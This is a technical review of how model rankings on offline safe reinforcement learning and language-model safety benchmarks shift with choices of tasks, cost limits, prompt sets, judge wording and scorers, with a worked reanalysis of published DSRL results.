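| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
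| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | About 10% |

Most random subsets therefore have the same winner as the full benchmark, but a deliberate search can find subsets that favour other methods. Among the subsets they drew, Omi and colleagues found one that clearly favoured BCQ, one that favoured the decision transformer and one that favoured ACT, a method that copies short sequences of actions. Each had at most 12 datasets, and the decision transformer's original evaluation included 12 robot tasks.

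DSRL's suites have 21, 8 and 9 tasks, so this problem can also affect their separate averages. The preprint's main table included only three of the nine driving tasks. By average cost, BC-Safe ranks fifth of seven on those three tasks (1.20) and second on all nine (0.58).

Task selection is hard to separate from the source of the data. Omi and colleagues divided the 57 datasets into five groups by what had produced them: humans, cloned policies, policies trained by reinforcement learning, scripted controllers, or a mixture of planners and trained policies. ACT led on the human and planner data, the decision transformer on cloned data, IQL on data from trained policies and BCQ on scripted data. The average Kendall's τ between the groups' rankings was about 0.17. Random groups of the same sizes agreed only slightly better, at about 0.26, so most of the disagreement comes from having few datasets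 in a group. The groups also contain different tasks. For example, all the locomotion data come from trained policies. DSRL has a similar overlap, since its rule-based data all come from driving and the rest from robots.

The researchers then trained a model to predict, from a dataset's features, which three of the ten algorithms would do best, and tested it on unseen environments. Its three suggestions included the best algorithm on 63% of datasets, compared with 47% for always suggesting the three best algorithms overall. The source of the data and the average episode length were the most informative features. Dataset size contributed little, although thinning the data affected the costs of BCQ-Lag and CPQ in DSRL.

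Episode length may also affect safety. Liu and colleagues point out that the Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym have almost identical definitions, yet many algorithms struggle to stay safe only in Safety-Gymnasium. They attribute this to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps. A filter that removes mostly short episodes could therefore change how the algorithms rank, even if it leaves the balance of safe and unsafe data unchanged.

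### Comparing variation between and within specifications

To attribute a change in rank to the data, an analyst should give every algorithm the same amount of tuning in every specification, retrain each one with its chosen settings on several new seeds, and keep the tasks fixed. The change between specifications then has to exceed the variation between seeds within each specification.

For algorithms A and B on datasets 1 and 2, the quantity to test is the change in the gap between them:

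$$\Delta=(\bar y_{A1}-\bar y_{B1})-(\bar y_{A2}-\bar y_{B2}),\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

Each $\bar y$ is an average over n independent runs, and σ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose A leads by 0.05 in normalized reward on the first dataset and trails by 0.05 on the second, so Δ is 0.10. If σ is 0.1, the standard error of Δ with three seeds is 0.115, and the reversal could easily be chance. With 16 seeds the standard error is 0.05, half of Δ, which is decent evidence that the gap changed. It does not establish which algorithm leads on either dataset, because each lead of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.035. Δ estimates the interaction between algorithm and specification in the variance components model.

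For a whole ranking, the analyst can train ten seeds and split them into two groups of five. Kendall's τ between the two groups on the same dataset shows how much the order changes by chance. The analyst then calculates τ between five seeds on one dataset and five on the other, so that both comparisons use equally noisy rankings. If τ averages 0.60 within datasets and 0.55 between them, the change of data has probably had little effect on the ranking, but an average of 0.10 between them shows that the data affect it.

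A change in scoring procedure alone lowers τ somewhat. Omi and colleagues ranked their algorithms twice on the same datasets, once by the average of the best quarter of settings and once by the results of retraining a good setting with five seeds. The τ between the two rankings was 0.94 by the interquartile mean and 0.83 by the optimality gap. A new dataset filter that gives a τ of 0.83 would therefore have changed the order no more than this change in scoring did.

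Retuning for every version of the data requires many more training runs. Trying 25 settings for seven algorithms on 38 tasks takes 6,650 runs, compared with 798 for three seeds without tuning. Keeping the original settings avoids the extra runs, but the results then also depend on how well those settings suit the new data. If CDT drops in rank after a filter, the filtered data may be worse for CDT, or CDT may only need a different learning rate. The difference matters to someone comparing algorithms, but not to a user who cannot retune.

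Omi and colleagues offer a compromise that takes less computation. For each algorithm, they pooled the best tenth of settings from every training environment and used the median of each hyperparameter as a new default. On 25 held-out environments, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with the software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new ones and 0.93 with full tuning. A multiverse analyst could derive such defaults once, from tasks outside the benchmark and from all versions of the data, and use them throughout. If the defaults came from the original version alone, algorithms whose best settings change with the data would have an advantage on that version but not on the others. This would create the kind of ranking reversals that the multiverse is supposed to measure.

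## Prompt sets and scorers in language-model safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks for language models test finished models, so a new dataset does not require retraining as it does in offline safe learning. Each benchmark has a set of prompts, many of which a model should refuse, and a scorer that classifies each response as safe or unsafe. The scorer usually combines a second language model, called the judge, with instructions, a rubric and a cut-off. The benchmark ranks models by the share of their responses that the scorer classifies as unsafe.

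Building a language-model safety benchmark involves choices similar to DSRL's: which candidate prompts to filter out, how many to take from each category of harm, and where to set the threshold for an unsafe response. But removing trajectories changes the policy that an algorithm learns, while removing prompts changes only which of a model's behaviours the benchmark samples. Results from language models therefore can't show how a filter on training data would affect a ranking. Violations are also less clearly defined for language models, because two reasonable scorers can disagree about whether the same answer is harmful, whereas a simulator adds up cost by a fixed rule.

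The experiments are at least cheap, since researchers can store each response once and apply as many scorers to it as they like.

### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) paired every prompt set with every scorer from five benchmarks, giving 25 combinations, and tested 13 open models on them. All five benchmarks derive their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. Four of the models were standard instruction-tuned models, three were "abliterated" models, which had been altered to stop them refusing, and six were fine-tuned variants, some of them for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers, so a difference between scorers on one prompt set can't come from chance variation in the answers.

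When each benchmark's prompts were paired with its own scorer, the average unsafe score was 0.57 for HarmEval, 0.21 for StrongREJECT, 0.20 for JailbreakBench and 0.97 for ForbiddenQuestions. HEx-PHI, which uses a five-point scale, averaged 2.5. The ForbiddenQuestions score is high mostly because its scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe. With the other four scorers, the unsafe rate for answers to the same prompts was between 12% and 45%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell kept the ForbiddenQuestions prompts but left its scorer out of the comparisons that follow, because a scorer that marks nearly every answer unsafe can't distinguish between models.

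Khan and Hadfield-Menell then measured how much a model's unsafe rate varies when either the scorer or the prompt set changes and the other stays fixed. Swapping scorers gave a median standard deviation of 0.155, and swapping prompt sets gave 0.099. They call this difference suggestive, not conclusive, and that seems right. Scorers caused more variation than prompt sets for eight of the 13 models, and a fair coin would give eight or more heads in 13 tosses 29% of the time. A test that also uses the sizes of the differences gave a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

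The table shows the spread for each benchmark's prompt set and scorer. A low number in the third column means that scorers largely agreed about answers to that benchmark's prompts, and a low number in the last column means that its scorer gave similar rates across prompt sets.

| Benchmark | How its makers chose prompts | Spread of its prompts across scorers | What its scorer counts as unsafe | Spread of its scorer across prompt sets |
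|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Specific questions with verifiable answers | 0.107 | Specific, convincing answers instead of refusals | 0.142 |
| JailbreakBench | Behaviours that a single text can carry out | 0.108 | Specific harmful details | 0.056 |
| HEx-PHI | A mix of human and automated construction | 0.142 | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | 0.090 |
| HarmEval | A high score from an older toxicity classifier | 0.197 | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 0.139 |

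The way prompts are filtered seems to affect how much the choice of scorer matters. HarmEval selected prompts for toxic language, but a prompt can sound toxic without having a clearly harmful answer. A model may respond with general discussion, which one scorer accepts and another rejects. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench selected prompts for which a harmful answer would be easy to recognize. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on four benchmarks that also differ in other ways. A direct test would apply different filters to the same pool of candidate prompts.

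Khan and Hadfield-Menell credit the JailbreakBench scorer's low spread to its strict rule. But a strict scorer labels few answers unsafe on any prompt set, and rates close to zero have little room to vary, so the low spread is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears.

### Which models changed places

All these spreads describe scores. To study the order, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models under each of the 20 combinations that remained.

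The models at either end of the ranking hardly moved. Gemma-2-9B was always among the three safest, and two of the three abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The standard deviation of rank was at most 0.78 for the six most stable models, and 1.3 to 2.6 for the seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, was the least stable and moved across nine positions. Another finance model and a medical one each moved across six.

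These changes are large enough to matter to anyone choosing between two mid-ranked models. But Khan and Hadfield-Menell report rank changes only across all combinations together, so it is unclear whether scorers or prompt sets caused more of them. Some of the rank changes between prompt sets may also be due to chance, since each model gave only one randomly sampled answer per prompt.

They also asked whether benchmarks agree about particular kinds of harm. For each category, they calculated the average Spearman correlation (on the same scale as Kendall's τ) between rankings from different benchmarks, and compared it with the category's correlation with other categories in the same benchmark. If a category measures something distinct, the correlation between benchmarks should be higher.

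| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of ten categories passed, all by less than 0.03. For privacy, the benchmark that produced a ranking is a better guide to the order of the models than the category is. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the answers on which the scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as a refusal that goes on to explain the topic. However, they matched categories only by name, so "privacy" may mean different things in two benchmarks, and the low correlation may reflect different questions rather than bad measurement.

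### Rewording the judge's instructions

The scorers in that experiment differ in judge, rubric and cut-off all at once. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) varied only the judge's instructions, keeping the judge model and the definition of harm fixed. The instructions either told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately or asked for a single overall verdict, and either gave it the role of an expert or did not. Each of the four combinations had three wordings with the same meaning, making 12 versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 to judge responses from six models, including itself, to the 400 prompts of HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark.

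DeepSeek V3's harmful rate changed the most, ranging from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Rewordings that kept the role and structure could still change it by 20.1 points. In every group of three wordings, the one that described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", or its counterpart without a role, gave the highest rates for most models.

The rankings changed much less than the scores. Zhang reports a mean Kendall's τ of 0.89 between the rankings, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96. The ranks below come from the published rates.

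| Model | Lowest and highest harmful rate | Rank across the 12 wordings, safest first |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0%, 4.2% | 1 throughout, once in a tie |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2%, 5.2% | 2 in ten, tied for 1 or 2 in the others |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9%, 17.7% | 3 in ten, 4 in one, tied for 2 in one |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8%, 21.9% | 3 to 5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9%, 26.6% | 4 or 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3%, 37.5% | 6 throughout |

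DeepSeek V3's score varies the most across the 12 wordings, but its rank never changes. Only two pairs of models reverse order: GLM-5 and Sonnet under two wordings, and Kimi and Sonnet under one. Zhang's reversal rates look more alarming, at 84% and 68% for these pairs and 56% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi. They measure how often a resampled set of prompts produces a reversal between any two of the 12 wordings, so one wording that differs from the rest is enough. They are not the chance that two particular wordings give different orders.

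A choice that barely changes the average score can still decide a close comparison between models. Zhang found that surface wording affected scores more than the structure of the instructions did, but structure seems to matter more for the ranking of GLM-5 and Sonnet. When the judge assesses claims one by one, Sonnet's harmful rate is lower under all six wordings, by an average of 3.7 points. When the judge gives a single overall verdict, the two models' averages are nearly equal and their order varies.

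The effect of wording also depends on the prompts. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across the wordings. No other category's rate moved by more than 5.4 points, and the rate for harassment did not move at all. Averaged over the six models, the rate for the whole benchmark moved by about 12 points, and copyright must account for 9 or 10 of them. If the copyright prompts were left out, the scorer would look far less sensitive to its instructions.

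In a smaller experiment, Zhang divided the 12 wordings among three judge models, and the mean τ fell to 0.74. Each judge received different wordings, so the wordings may also have contributed to the fall. Neither experiment shows which instructions are most accurate, because Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison.

### The judges' share of the variance

A decomposition of the variance in scores on the safety benchmark AILuminate points more clearly to the judge, but it covers only scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used four models' responses to 36 of the benchmark's demonstration prompts, leaving 141 items after three refusals to answer were excluded. Three judges scored the items repeatedly under five wordings of the instructions. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the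 average score.

Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the same wording, and 20.8% from differences between items. Wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, which seems to conflict with Zhang's results. Both results could hold if a given wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, because the effect would then cancel in an average over judges. Zhang's main experiment had only one judge, so the effect couldn't cancel there. Wording also had few AILuminate responses to affect, because about 94% of them were clearly safe.

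The exact percentage could easily change because there were only three judges, but the three judge-related terms together stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one judge. He estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all the wordings with eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much and cut the standard error by only 5% more.

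These results do not measure changes in rank. Messing treated each prompt-response pair as one item, so the analysis has no separate term for judges who favour particular models. The 43.8% could be correct even if all three judges would rank the four models identically.

### Answer format and composite scores

Changing the answer format also changes the scorer, because a program can check a multiple-choice letter but free text needs a judge. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studies the effects of this change and of scaffolds, which are programs that make several calls to a model and combine the results. The main experiment has 60,112 scored responses from six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, refusal, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user holds).

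Gringras wrote 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended forms and gave them to five models. The open-ended form raised the average score by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy. It also moved Claude Opus 4.6 into first place on sycophancy, ahead of GPT-5.2, which had led on multiple choice. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model resisted the user's opinion. The first column of figures comes from the main experiment, which used multiple choice.

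| Model | Multiple choice, 500 questions | Multiple choice, 70 questions | Open-ended, same 70 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 15.0 | 29.3 |

Opus also leads on the 500 multiple-choice questions, so the change of winner depends as much on using the smaller set of questions as on the format. Kendall's τ is 0.6 between the two formats on the 70 questions and 0.8 between the two multiple-choice columns. With 70 questions, a lead of a few points is weak evidence in either format.

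The map-reduce scaffold changed the order more. It splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers. On the 500 sycophancy questions, it lowered Opus's score from 49.0 to 32.2 and raised Llama's from 11.0 to 29.8. GPT-5.2 moved into first place and Opus fell to third, and the new order had a τ of 0.4 with the original. Part of the problem is that the model usually doesn't see the answer options while it works on the parts. On 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of five models, and none of it for Llama.

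Gringras also estimated the reliability of an average over the four benchmarks and found a generalizability coefficient of only 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. If disagreement between benchmarks were the only source of error, raising the coefficient to 0.80 would take about 48 such benchmarks. But with only six models and four benchmarks, the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the average may be almost useless as a measure of a model's general safety or may already be quite reliable. Gringras reasonably concludes that nobody should decide whether to deploy a model based on one composite number.

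Benchmark choice explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and scaffold choice explained 0.5%. The interaction between model and benchmark, which matters more for rank, explained 1.9%.

This study also includes two specification curves, so it is the closest in this group to a multiverse analysis. Gringras listed 29 analytic decisions in advance, then varied three of them in a main curve with 18 specifications and nine in an exploratory curve with 384. The loss under map-reduce was significant in all 18. A scaffold in which a second agent criticizes the first answer lowered safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis, yet 74.2% of the exploratory specifications showed a significant improvement. Replacing the judge with a program that looks for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The curves cover the effects of scaffolds but don't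 show how often the ranking of models changed.

### Changes that left the order intact

Several researchers changed the prompts substantially and got nearly the same ranking. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) provide the most direct test of a prompt filter in *SSP-Bench*. They built a program that writes new safety questions on demand. Three small models answer each batch of candidate questions, and the program uses their results to focus the next batch on topics where models score differently. A separate, larger group of models then helps select the final questions.

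Deniz and colleagues replaced the three small filter models with three much stronger ones and regenerated the safety benchmark. The new models refused 76.8% of the candidate questions on average, compared with 58.6% for the old ones. Even so, the rankings of the tested models on the two benchmarks had a Kendall's τ of 0.928. Rankings from three complete reruns of the original program had an average pairwise τ of about 0.93, so replacing the filter models changed the order no more than rerunning the program did.

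The same replacement gave a τ of 0.969 for questions about factual accuracy. That is oddly higher than the average of about 0.74 between reruns, so the two kinds of figure may not be fully comparable. The test also covers only the first stage of filtering, because the models that helped select the final questions stayed the same.

Changing the judge had a slightly larger effect. When a second safety classifier scored the same responses, τ was 0.862. No model moved by more than two places, and the three safest and three least safe models stayed the same.

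In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found an even steadier order in a benchmark that ranks models as content moderators. The models decide whether to flag about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets. With about 100 items per dataset, the Spearman correlation with the full ranking was at least 0.99, and dropping any one dataset left the order unchanged. However, the main ranking has only five models, and their overall macro-F1 scores are far apart (0.82, 0.79, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.44). Hu also lists three models outside the ranking that score 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84, and their order would probably be less stable.

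The choice of items hardly affects the ranking of Hu's five models, but the type of error scored does. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flags the fewest harmless items (10%) but misses the most harmful ones (54%). Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flags 85% of harmless items and misses only 8% of harmful ones. Ranking the five models by misses instead of false alarms largely reverses their order (τ = −0.6).

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, helps to explain why a small sample of prompts can be enough. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the following model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models:

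$$P_j(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}},\qquad I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)$$

$P_j(\theta)$ is the probability that a language model with ability θ passes prompt j. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which that probability is one half, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the prompt separates models above and below that point. $I_j$ is the information the prompt provides. It is close to zero when nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails, so removing such prompts loses little information.

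About ten prompts, chosen one at a time to suit each model, gave rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on three benchmarks. Random selection came close for strictness in refusing, where 25 random prompts gave a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.94 for 25 chosen ones. The gap was wider for truthfulness, with correlations of 0.67 for random prompts and 0.83 for chosen ones. The models range from about one billion to about a trillion parameters, so many pairs differ greatly in safety. Ranking only the ten best models, which differ less, would need more prompts.

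### Averages that mix different tests

Choosing prompts from one benchmark is a much smaller change than choosing which benchmarks to average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their eight benchmarks measure three distinct abilities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, and scores on HarmBench correlated negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. An average over the two depends on how many prompts of each kind it includes, much as a policy's score in DSRL would depend on the weights given to reward and cost.

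Deniz and colleagues compared the model ranking from their generated safety questions with that of an existing leaderboard that averages nine tests, and found the two unrelated (τ = −0.016). Seven of the nine tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the other two check its output for harmful language. Using only the seven refusal tests raised τ to 0.670. Qwen3.5-27B placed last of 14 models on the leaderboard but third on the generated questions.

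They conclude that mixing different tests is a general flaw of safety leaderboards, but their second example, the HELM Safety leaderboard, supports this less well. Its average of all tests had a τ of 0.600 with the new questions, compared with 0.511 for the refusal tests alone, so mixing did no visible damage there. The comparison covers only ten models, however, and the difference is not reliable either way.

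Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can also rank models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks. Rankings from safety benchmarks with the same stated subject, such as bias or refusal, often correlated weakly, and some correlations were near zero or negative. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than subject did. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model judge and those without, sharing a subject no longer predicted higher agreement.

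This pattern fits the evidence that scorers affect rankings but doesn't prove that they do. The benchmarks with judges also have different questions from the others, and two of the three subjects in that subset are abilities rather than safety topics. Desai and colleagues point out that low agreement may also be legitimate, because a broad subject such as bias can have several unrelated parts.

### How large a gap has to be

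Whether two models keep their order depends on how large the gap between them is relative to how much it varies across specifications. Apart from chance variation between runs, only the interaction term of the variance components model can change the gap.

Across Zhang's 12 wordings, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate averages 24.7 points above MiniMax M2's, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The smallest gap is 12.7 points, so the order never changes. GLM-5's rate averages only 1.9 points above Sonnet's, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and their order does change. The first pair keeps its order even though its gap varies nearly four times as much, because its average gap is 13 times as large.

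The sample of prompts adds its own uncertainty. If two models answer the same n prompts and get different verdicts on a share q of them, the standard error of the gap g between their unsafe rates is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{q-g^2}{n}}$$

If two models receive different verdicts on 10% of 400 prompts and their scores differ by 2 points, the standard error of that gap is 1.6 points. A 2-point lead is weak evidence even with a perfect scorer, while a 10-point lead would be safe from this source of error.

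Leading models often score close together because many safety tests have become too easy. Deniz and colleagues report average scores of at least 97.5% on widely used safety tests. On the leaderboard they examined, 14.1 points separated the best model from the worst, compared with 47.7 on their own questions. The range is wider partly because they deliberately selected questions on which models disagree. Such questions make a ranking easier to reproduce, but the scores no longer measure how often a model would fail on harmful requests in ordinary use.

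## A worked multiverse from published results

DSRL's results table is detailed enough for a small multiverse analysis without any new training. Liu and colleagues list the average reward and cost of seven algorithms on each of 38 tasks, so anyone can change the scoring rule or drop a task and see whether the winner changes. Costs below are normalized so that the limit is 1, and the calculations use task scores published to two decimal places.

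### The starting rule

The baseline rule picks the algorithm with the highest average reward among those with an average cost of at most 1. The table gives the averages over the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and the nine MetaDrive tasks.

| Algorithm | Safety-Gymnasium reward, cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym reward, cost | MetaDrive reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
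| BC-Safe | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39, 2.70 | 0.48, 3.80 | 0.02, 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |

BC-Safe wins the first two suites because it is the only algorithm within the limit in both. In MetaDrive, four algorithms are within the limit, and CDT has the highest reward among them.

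Liu and colleagues describe CDT as outperforming BC-Safe on most tasks. This is narrowly correct under the rule that puts safe agents first, with CDT ranking higher on 20 of the 38 tasks, BC-Safe on 17, and a tie on one. It doesn't conflict with BC-Safe's two suite wins, because those are based on an average over tasks rather than a count of tasks won.

### A slightly looser limit

CDT's average cost is 1.058 across the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks (22.21/21) and 1.036 across the 8 Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks (8.29/8), so it exceeds the limit by about 6% and 4%, respectively. If the rule allowed an average cost of up to 1.1, CDT would win all three suites.

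For already trained policies, a limit of 1.1 is the same as scoring Safety-Gymnasium at thresholds of 22, 44 and 88 instead of 20, 40 and 80. The benchmark's limits are round numbers, and nothing about the simulated robots makes 20 a better choice than 22. Someone with a real limit of 20 should still keep to it.

The same tolerance would change a more recent result. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced B2R in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. B2R is a relative of CDT that trains only on safe trajectories and relabels their costs so that each appears to start with the full allowance. They report that B2R has the best average score in every suite, which is true under the baseline rule. But its average reward is 0.42 in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.62 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, compared with 0.54 and 0.68 for CDT in the same table. With a limit of 1.1, CDT would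 rank first in both.

Averaging over all 38 tasks also brings CDT within the cost limit, even when the limit is exactly 1. Its total cost is 22.21 + 8.29 + 7.24 = 37.74, which gives an average of 37.74/38 = 0.993. CDT exceeds the limit in two of the three suites, but its low costs in the driving tasks offset the excess. It would therefore rank above BC-Safe overall, with a reward of 0.54 against 0.34.

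### Which tasks to include

The next table breaks down the Safety-Gymnasium totals. Each of the first four rows lists costs for the point robot at levels 1 and 2, then the car robot at levels 1 and 2. The velocity tasks are in the order Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant.

| Tasks | CDT costs | Sum | BC-Safe costs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 1.68, 1.57, 1.60, 1.58 | 6.43 | 0.52, 1.10, 0.85, 0.63 | 3.10 |
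| Circle | 0.69, 1.05, 1.73, 2.53 | 6.00 | 0.16, 0.99, 1.38, 3.38 | 5.91 |
| Goal | 1.12, 1.34, 1.21, 1.25 | 4.92 | 0.54, 0.78, 0.28, 0.51 | 2.11 |
| Push | 0.48, 0.65, 0.40, 1.30 | 2.83 | 0.43, 0.80, 0.33, 0.45 | 2.01 |
| Velocity | 0.96, 0.61, 0.01, 0.06, 0.39 | 2.03 | 1.07, 0.67, 0.54, 0.04, 0.29 | 2.61 |
| All 21 | | 22.21 | | 15.74 |

CDT's average cost over the remaining 20 tasks falls to 1 or below only if its cost on the removed task is at least 2.21, and only CarCircle2 meets that threshold. Without CarCircle2, the average is 19.68/20 = 0.98, and CDT ranks first with a reward of 0.53 against BC-Safe's 0.33. Removing CarCircle1, which has the next highest cost, leaves the average at 1.02 and BC-Safe in first place. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, removing AntCircle alone also puts CDT first, by lowering its average cost to 0.93.

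There are defensible reasons for choosing a subset of tasks, although dropping a single inconvenient one would look suspicious. A benchmark maker might leave out tasks on which every algorithm is unsafe, because those tasks can't be used to identify a safe algorithm. In Safety-Gymnasium, these are PointButton2 and the two car Circle tasks.

Researchers have also published results on different subsets. The main text of Liu and colleagues' preprint shows results for 15 of the 21 tasks, and *Certified Safety Curation* uses a different 15. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 17 in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The table shows the baseline rule applied to each subset, using DSRL's own scores throughout.

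| Selection | Tasks left out | CDT's average cost | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suite | None | 22.21/21 = 1.06 | BC-Safe |
| One task dropped | CarCircle2 | 19.68/20 = 0.98 | CDT |
| Tasks with at least one safe algorithm | PointButton2, CarCircle1, CarCircle2 | 16.38/18 = 0.91 | CDT |
| DSRL preprint, main text | All Circle tasks, Hopper, Ant | 15.21/15 = 1.01 | BC-Safe |
| *Certified Safety Curation* | All Push tasks, CarCircle1, CarCircle2 | 15.12/15 = 1.01 | BC-Safe |
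| Bai and colleagues | All Button tasks | 15.78/17 = 0.93 | CDT |

BC-Safe has the lower average cost and CDT the higher average reward in all six rows. The winner changes because CDT's cost is within the limit in some rows and above it in others.

The 21 tasks are themselves a selection from the many that the simulator allows. CDT's cost has a standard deviation of 0.63 across these tasks, so its average has a standard error of about 0.14, more than twice the 0.058 by which that average exceeds the limit. Under a normal approximation, CDT's average would be within the limit in about a third of random draws of 21 tasks from this list with replacement.

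### One driving task

In MetaDrive, a single result determines whether BC-Safe looks safe. Its costs on the three driving tasks in the preprint's main text are 0.14, 0.21 and 3.25, which average 1.20. The average over all nine driving tasks is 5.19/9 = 0.58.

The 3.25 comes from the task with hard roads and sparse traffic. The other eight average only 0.24. Of the 84 ways to choose three tasks from the nine, the 28 that include this task all put BC-Safe over the limit, and the other 56 leave it well within.

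The 3.25 looks odd next to 0.40 and 0.22 for the other two hard-road tasks. It could be real, since small imitation errors can make BC-Safe unsafe, but it would be worth retraining BC-Safe on this task to check. Su and colleagues and Bai and colleagues print the same value, but their other BC-Safe scores also match DSRL's, so they probably reused the published results rather than confirming them independently.

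The three-task selection also makes the winner in MetaDrive depend on the tolerance. On these tasks, BCQ-Lag has an average cost of 1.007, and its reward is 0.51, compared with CDT's 0.34. CDT wins at a cost limit of 1, but BCQ-Lag would win at 1.1. On all nine tasks, BCQ-Lag's average cost is 2.05 and the tolerance makes no difference.

### Counting tasks

Counting safe tasks instead of averaging costs favours BC-Safe over CDT, by 17 tasks to 9 in Safety-Gymnasium and by 6 to 5 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Raising the cost limit to 1.1 per task would still leave BC-Safe ahead in Safety-Gymnasium, by 19 to 10.

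In MetaDrive, however, BEAR-Lag and CPQ are safe on all nine tasks, BC-Safe on eight and CDT on seven. BEAR-Lag and CPQ earn almost no reward, so the count of safe tasks should also require a minimum reward.

Another option is to count the tasks on which an algorithm has the highest reward among the safe ones. Su and colleagues report both counts for B2R, which was safe on 35 of the 38 tasks and had the highest reward on 20. Among DSRL's seven algorithms, with ties split equally, this second count gives:

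- 6 for BC-Safe and 5.5 for CDT in Safety-Gymnasium, where no algorithm is safe on three of the tasks
- 5 for CDT and 1 for BC-Safe in Bullet-Safety-Gym
- 6 for CDT and 3 for BC-Safe in MetaDrive

The half points come from two tasks where the leading rewards are equal to two decimal places. One of them is Ant, where BC-Safe and CDT both score 0.98. Reporting a third decimal place could therefore change the winner in Safety-Gymnasium.

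### Comparing the order of all seven

So far only first place has mattered. The table ranks all seven algorithms by average cost, from lowest to highest.

| Rank | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BC-Safe | BC-Safe | CPQ |
| 2 | CDT | CDT | BEAR-Lag |
| 3 | COptiDICE | CPQ | BC-Safe |
| 4 | BEAR-Lag | COptiDICE | CDT |
| 5 | CPQ | BCQ-Lag | BCQ-Lag |
| 6 | BC-All | BC-All | BC-All |
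| 7 | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag | COptiDICE |

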